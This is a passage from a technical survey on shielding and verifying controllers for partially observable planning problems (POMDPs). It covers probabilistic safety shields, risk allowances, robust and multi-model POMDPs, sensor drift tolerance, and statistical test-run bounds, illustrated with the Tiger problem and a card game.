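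Such a rule can accept some risk. In the Tiger problem, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and the player can listen for noisy hints about which one. Listening never makes her certain, so a shield that requires safety with probability 1 would never let her open either door. A learned rule lets her open a door once she is sure enough.

But the number in the rule describes how the planner usually behaved. Nobody has computed the probability of a disaster for a system that follows the rule, and a mistake that appears throughout the recordings becomes part of it. Mazzi and colleagues tested the method by setting one POMCP parameter wrongly, which caused occasional bad decisions. The shield improved the results on Tiger and on a robot that regulates its speed, even when they learned the rule from runs with some wrong actions. This is evidence that the method catches occasional mistakes, but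 it doesn't guarantee safety.

### When some risk is unavoidable

A probability-1 shield allows no actions if every action carries some risk. For example, the initial support of the lever machine with a possible hidden fault contains the faulty state, which may crash after any action. The shield therefore blocks every action, although alternating the lever is safe with probability 1/2. In the duplicate-card game, no guess is ever certain, so a shield for safety alone allows drawing but never guessing.

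*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) lists this restriction among the limits of existing POMDP shields and aims instead for probabilistic guarantees over a finite number of steps. Recent work has also tried to build shields for risk thresholds, mostly for systems with a visible state.

A shield can limit the risk at each step, but small risks add up. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give an example with an unavoidable final risk of 0.1 and two earlier decisions, each of which can add another risk of 0.1. If the limit on total risk is 0.2, the agent can take one of the risky actions, for a total of 0.19, but taking both raises the total to 0.271. At the second decision, a memoryless shield has no record of whether the agent has already taken the first risk. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning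 MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a memoryless shield to keep the computation manageable, and acknowledges that the system may reach a state where the guarantee no longer holds.

The same problem affects *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), which does cover hidden states. It starts from a shield for the fully observable system and permits an action only if, under every belief that fits the history, the probability that this shield would allow the action meets a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.99, each step may carry a 1% chance of an action that the original shield forbids. If every step carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one such action in 100 steps would be about 63%.

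Remembering the history helps, but Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both guarantee a threshold and leave every acceptable policy alone. Suppose a coin flip sends the system to room A or room B, and in each room the agent can choose a safe action or one that surely ends in disaster. The allowed risk is 0.5. A policy that chooses the disastrous action in only one room is acceptable, but one that chooses it in both always fails. Each run visits only one room, so the shield can't tell what the policy would do in the other. To guarantee the threshold, it has to block the disastrous action in at least one room, which interferes with a policy that was acceptable.

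Heck and colleagues therefore offer shields that give up either safety or some permissiveness. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible in the branches it doesn't see, so it would allow both reckless actions. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst and would block both. In their experiments, the pessimistic shield permitted the same actions as a classical shield for probability 1. A third kind is built up from recorded behaviour. It allows a new choice only if the worst policy it then permits stays within the limit, so it would accept whichever reckless action it met first and refuse the other. This shield is always safe and much less restrictive than the pessimistic one, but it can need a large set of recorded choices. It can add new choices only after a run has ended, because updating during the run can let unsafe policies through.

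*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the remaining risk allowance part of the state. With each action, the agent divides its allowance among the possible next states. Suppose the allowance is 0.1 and an action has a 0.04 probability of immediate disaster. If disaster doesn't occur, the next state can have an allowance of at most 0.0625, since $0.04+0.96\times0.0625=0.1$. The allowance must never fall below a computed upper bound on the lowest risk achievable from that state, so the agent always has a way to continue within its allowance. Any policy that follows these rules stays within the original limit.

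The same accounting would work for a POMDP, because the belief MDP is itself an MDP. It needs an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk from each belief. In general nobody can compute that risk exactly, but a finite-state controller checked by Storm gives an upper bound. The program can compute this bound the way SAYNT computes its cut-off values, using the lowest risk instead of the highest chance of success. The planner could take extra risks as long as switching to the controller would still keep the total within the limit. Unlike a shield for probability 1, this one would need the exact belief at every step, which POMCP doesn't compute.

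## When the model is wrong

When Storm accepts a controller, the result holds for the POMDP in the model file. The planner and the shields use the same file, so none of these tools can reveal that the real system behaves differently.

### A certificate of 0.75 and a success rate of 0.46

The two-draw controller for the missing-card game has a certified success probability of 0.75. After two equal cards, it guesses the next number in the cycle 1, 2, 3. The certificate assumes that both remaining cards are equally likely at every draw.

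Suppose the real deck is badly shuffled, and the lower of the two remaining cards comes up with probability 0.9. The controller now loses far more often:

| Missing card | Pair that leads to a wrong guess | Probability of that pair | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | two 2s | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 2 | two 3s | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 3 | two 1s | 0.81 | 0.19 |

Each card is missing with probability 1/3, so the controller succeeds with probability 0.457. If the lower card comes up with probability $p$, the success probability is $\tfrac23+\tfrac23p-p^2$. A small bias from $p=0.5$ to $p=0.6$ lowers it from 0.75 to 0.71.

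Another controller differs in a single table entry, naming card 1 after two 2s. It also succeeds with probability 0.75 on the fair deck, so we can't distinguish the two controllers by checking the original model. On the biased deck, it succeeds with probability 0.72.

The four-node controller from the first section, which keeps drawing until it sees a different card, wins with probability 1 for any fixed $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. With $p=0.9$ it needs about 10 draws on average, compared with 3 at $p=0.5$. Its guarantee depends only on which draws are possible, not on how likely they are. It fails only if one of the two cards never comes up, because it then draws forever.

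### Intervals instead of numbers

A robust POMDP replaces the exact transition probabilities with a set of allowed values. In the simplest version, as *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) defines it, each possible transition has an interval of probabilities, and impossible transitions keep probability 0. An imaginary opponent, usually called nature, picks the probabilities from these intervals. A controller's value is the lowest probability of success that nature can force, so if that value meets a required threshold, the controller meets it for every allowed choice of probabilities.

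Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, use the common assumption that nature chooses independently for each state-action pair and may choose again at every step. They prove that solving such a model is equivalent to solving a two-player game with limited information. An algorithm can therefore decide in exponential time whether some policy is safe with probability 1 whatever nature does. The same question with a probability threshold below 1 is undecidable, as it already is for a single POMDP.

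Checking a fixed controller is much easier. The transition probabilities of the product chain are intervals, and each round of value iteration shifts as much probability as the intervals allow towards the riskiest successors. In the card game, suppose each remaining card comes up with probability between 0.4 and 0.6. In the worst case, the pair that leads to a wrong guess has probability $0.6^2=0.36$, whichever card is missing, so the certified success probability of the two-draw controller is 0.64.

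This is lower than the 0.71 for a deck with $p=0.6$, because nature may favour the lower card when 1 or 3 is missing and the higher card when 2 is missing. A real shuffling fault might not switch like this, but intervals can't express that several probabilities depend on a common cause, so the bound, though sound, may be pessimistic.

Letting nature choose the probabilities again at every step can add pessimism. Suppose a machine fails if two coin tosses differ, and the coin shows heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. If the probability is fixed, the risk is at most 0.5. If nature can choose again after seeing the first toss, the risk can reach 0.6. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) calls the first case full stickiness and the second zero stickiness. A controller that withstands zero stickiness also withstands full stickiness.

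### A finite list of models

A hidden-model POMDP avoids this pessimism by listing the possible models one by one. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, define it as a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but different transition probabilities and rewards. One of them is the true model from start to finish, and the controller doesn't know which. The aim is to find the controller $\pi$ with the best worst-case value,

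$$\max_\pi\ \min_i\ V_i^{\pi},$$

where $V_i^\pi$ is the value of $\pi$ in model $i$.

Suppose the card player faces one of two decks, in which the lower card comes up with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and may draw only twice. After two different cards she knows the answer. After two 1s or two 3s, both remaining guesses are equally good, so only her guess after two 2s matters. If she guesses 3 in that case, her overall probability of success is 0.46 on the first deck and 0.72 on the second. Guessing 1 swaps these probabilities. Every deterministic controller therefore has a worst-case value of at most 0.46. If she flips a fair coin between the two guesses, she succeeds with probability 0.59 on both decks.

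Randomness therefore helps here, although it never raises the best achievable safety in a single POMDP. The example also shows that treating the unknown model as one more hidden part of the state, with equal odds for each deck, isn't enough, because all three controllers average 0.59 and maximising the average doesn't favour the one with the best worst case.

Such sets of models can arise when experts disagree. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, use the protection of an endangered bird species as an example, and they also allow the models to differ in their sensors. On versions of Rock Sample, their robust policies earned nearly as much reward as policies optimised for the true model, and far more than a policy optimised for the wrong one. But they could solve only small models, with at most 99 states. On a 3 × 3 grid, computing a robust policy took twice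 as long as solving all the models separately with two models, 18 times as long with three and 65 times with four.

Complexity results are more favorable when the number of steps is fixed in advance. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) shows that planning for the worst case among finitely many models is in PSPACE, the same complexity class as planning for a single POMDP.

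### Training on the worst model

For larger sets, Galesloot and colleagues use a loop called rfPG (robust finite-memory policy gradient):

1. Solve a small sample of the models to estimate how many memory nodes the controller needs, and start with a controller that chooses its actions and next nodes at random.
2. Combine all the models into one MDP. Wherever several models behave identically, they share a transition. Where they differ, the MDP has a choice between the variants.
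3. Run the controller in this MDP and use PAYNT to find the model in which it does worst. PAYNT searches sets of models here, much as it searches sets of controllers in ordinary synthesis.
4. Change the controller's probabilities in ten small steps, each in the direction that most improves its value in that worst model.
5. Return to step 3 and keep the best controller found so far.

Improving the controller for one model can make it worse for another, so progress isn't steady and the loop isn't guaranteed to find the best controller. But PAYNT computes the worst-case value over the whole set, so the reported value is a bound that holds for every model in it.

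In a small example, a robot must cross a grid in a wind that can push it south. An obstacle stands in one of three places, and the robot can detect only whether the obstacle is in its current row. Each controller optimised for one obstacle position averages at least one collision when the obstacle is in some other position. The rfPG controller needs only two memory nodes, and its worst-case value corresponds to at most a 2% chance of a single collision.

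On the largest set, with about 131,000 models of up to 737 states each, the best competing method reached 64% of rfPG's worst-case value. The competitors had to train on ten randomly chosen models because they couldn't handle the full set. On a problem with 1,600 models, however, rfPG's own result was 23% better after training on ten of them than after an hour with all of them.

The robust version of Lexpop uses the same kind of loop with a neural network. It trains the network, extracts a finite-state controller, finds the controller's worst model with PAYNT and adds that model to a collection. The next round of training uses the whole collection, whereas rfPG trains only on the latest worst model. Hudák and colleagues ran both methods ten times per problem, for an hour each time. These are the best worst-case values, where higher is better:

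| Problem | States | Models | rfPG | Lexpop with SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299.40 | 297.65 |
| obstacles-8-5 | 380 | 12,000 | −193.93 | −207.63 |
| network | 4,000 | 140 | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| avoid | 13,000 | 1,600 | −139.84 | −140.88 |
| drone-2-6-1 | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| avoid-large | 45,000 | 7,056 | −166.14 | −141.63 |
| moving_obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2,036.71 | −76.45 |

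rfPG is ahead on the two smallest problems and far behind on the largest. Each of its steps computes a gradient over the complete state space, which becomes very slow. On the drone and moving-obstacle problems, Hudák and colleagues had to limit rfPG to controllers with one node so that it could finish even its first round. Part of the gap may therefore come from missing memory.

Searching for the worst model matters for Lexpop too. When Hudák and colleagues trained on randomly chosen drone models instead, training became unstable and the extracted controller had a much lower worst-case value.

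Both loops look for the controller with the best worst-case performance across the models. Given a fixed threshold, SMPMC, the method from *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking*, can determine whether a single controller of a given shape meets it in every model.

CPLUS could use a similar check, although Chakraborty and colleagues tested it only on single models. PAYNT would find the worst model, and Storm would return the failing paths in that model. Learning could then continue as before, provided that the planner's policy is safe enough in every model. Getting such a policy from DESPOT is harder, because it plans for one model or for a weighted mixture of several. In the game with two decks, a policy that is optimal for the mixture can do badly on one deck.

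### Outside the set

A robust guarantee holds only for the models in the chosen set. In one experiment by Galesloot and colleagues with 12,000 possible obstacle layouts, rfPG trained a controller on ten of them and reached a worst-case value of −149 on those ten. On the full set, the same controller's worst case was −220. A certificate based on only the ten layouts would have been correct for those layouts but would have overstated the controller's worst-case performance on the full set.

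Dividing continuous space into cells causes an error that wider probability intervals don't easily fix. Suppose a robot rolls 10 centimetres per step towards a ledge and starts at a random point in the last cell, which is one metre wide. A grid model records only the cell, so it gives the robot a 0.1 probability of falling at every step. After ten steps, the checker computes a 35% chance that the robot is still safe, but the real robot has certainly fallen. If the robot hasn't fallen yet, its real probability of falling at the next step depends on how long it has been in the cell, and rises from 0.1 at the first step to 1 at the tenth. An interval that covers all these values has to reach 1, so the model then allows the robot to fall with certainty at the first step.

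Sensors can also change after deployment. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, compute how much change a given controller can tolerate. They define this as the largest $\delta$ for which the controller's value stays above a limit even if every observation probability shifts by up to $\delta$. Increasing $\delta$ can't improve the worst case, so they can find the largest one by bisection.

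The tolerances differ greatly between problems. In the Tiger problem, a shift of 0.0031 can reduce the controller's value by 5%, and a shift of 0.0469 can reduce it by 85%. On a 5 × 5 Rock Sample grid, a 5% loss requires a shift of 0.1413, and the largest possible shift reduces the value by no more than 35%. For a Rock Sample problem with 16,385 states, the computation took about half an hour.

An operator can compare the resulting figure with regular calibration tests, but a sensor that keeps drifting will eventually leave the tolerated range. Kraske and colleagues also assume that impossible observations stay impossible, but a broken sensor may produce a reading that has no entry in the controller's table.

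### What test runs add

Simulating the model that Storm has already checked adds nothing, because Storm computes the value directly. Test runs are useful when they come from the real system or from a more detailed simulator. If a controller succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent runs, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, puts its true success probability at no less than

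$$\hat p-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\tau)}{2n}}$$

with confidence $1-\tau$, and an upper bound follows in the same way. With 100 games and 95% confidence, the allowance is 0.12. A player who wins 46 of 100 games with the biased deck can therefore conclude that the true probability is below 0.59, so the certified 0.75 can't be right for this deck. Smaller errors take much longer to find. If the lower card comes up with probability 0.55, success falls only to 0.73, and the allowance shrinks to that difference only after about 4,100 games.

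An engineer can also estimate the intervals for a robust model from data. Suppose the engineer records 1,000 draws from each of the three possible decks, and each card comes up exactly half the time. With 95% confidence, all three true probabilities then lie within 0.049 of one half. For every model within these intervals, the two-draw controller provably succeeds with probability at least 0.70. To collect this data, the engineer must know which card is missing, information the controller doesn't have.

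Showing that a failure is rare takes as many test runs as it takes planner scenarios. After 2,995 runs without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.001. This bound applies only to runs of the tested length and assumes that later use resembles the tests, so it doesn't cover a new site or a sensor that has aged since.

Repeated testing also weakens the bound. If a team tests fourteen controllers whose risk is just above the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 51%. To avoid this, the team can choose its controller first and then test it on new runs.
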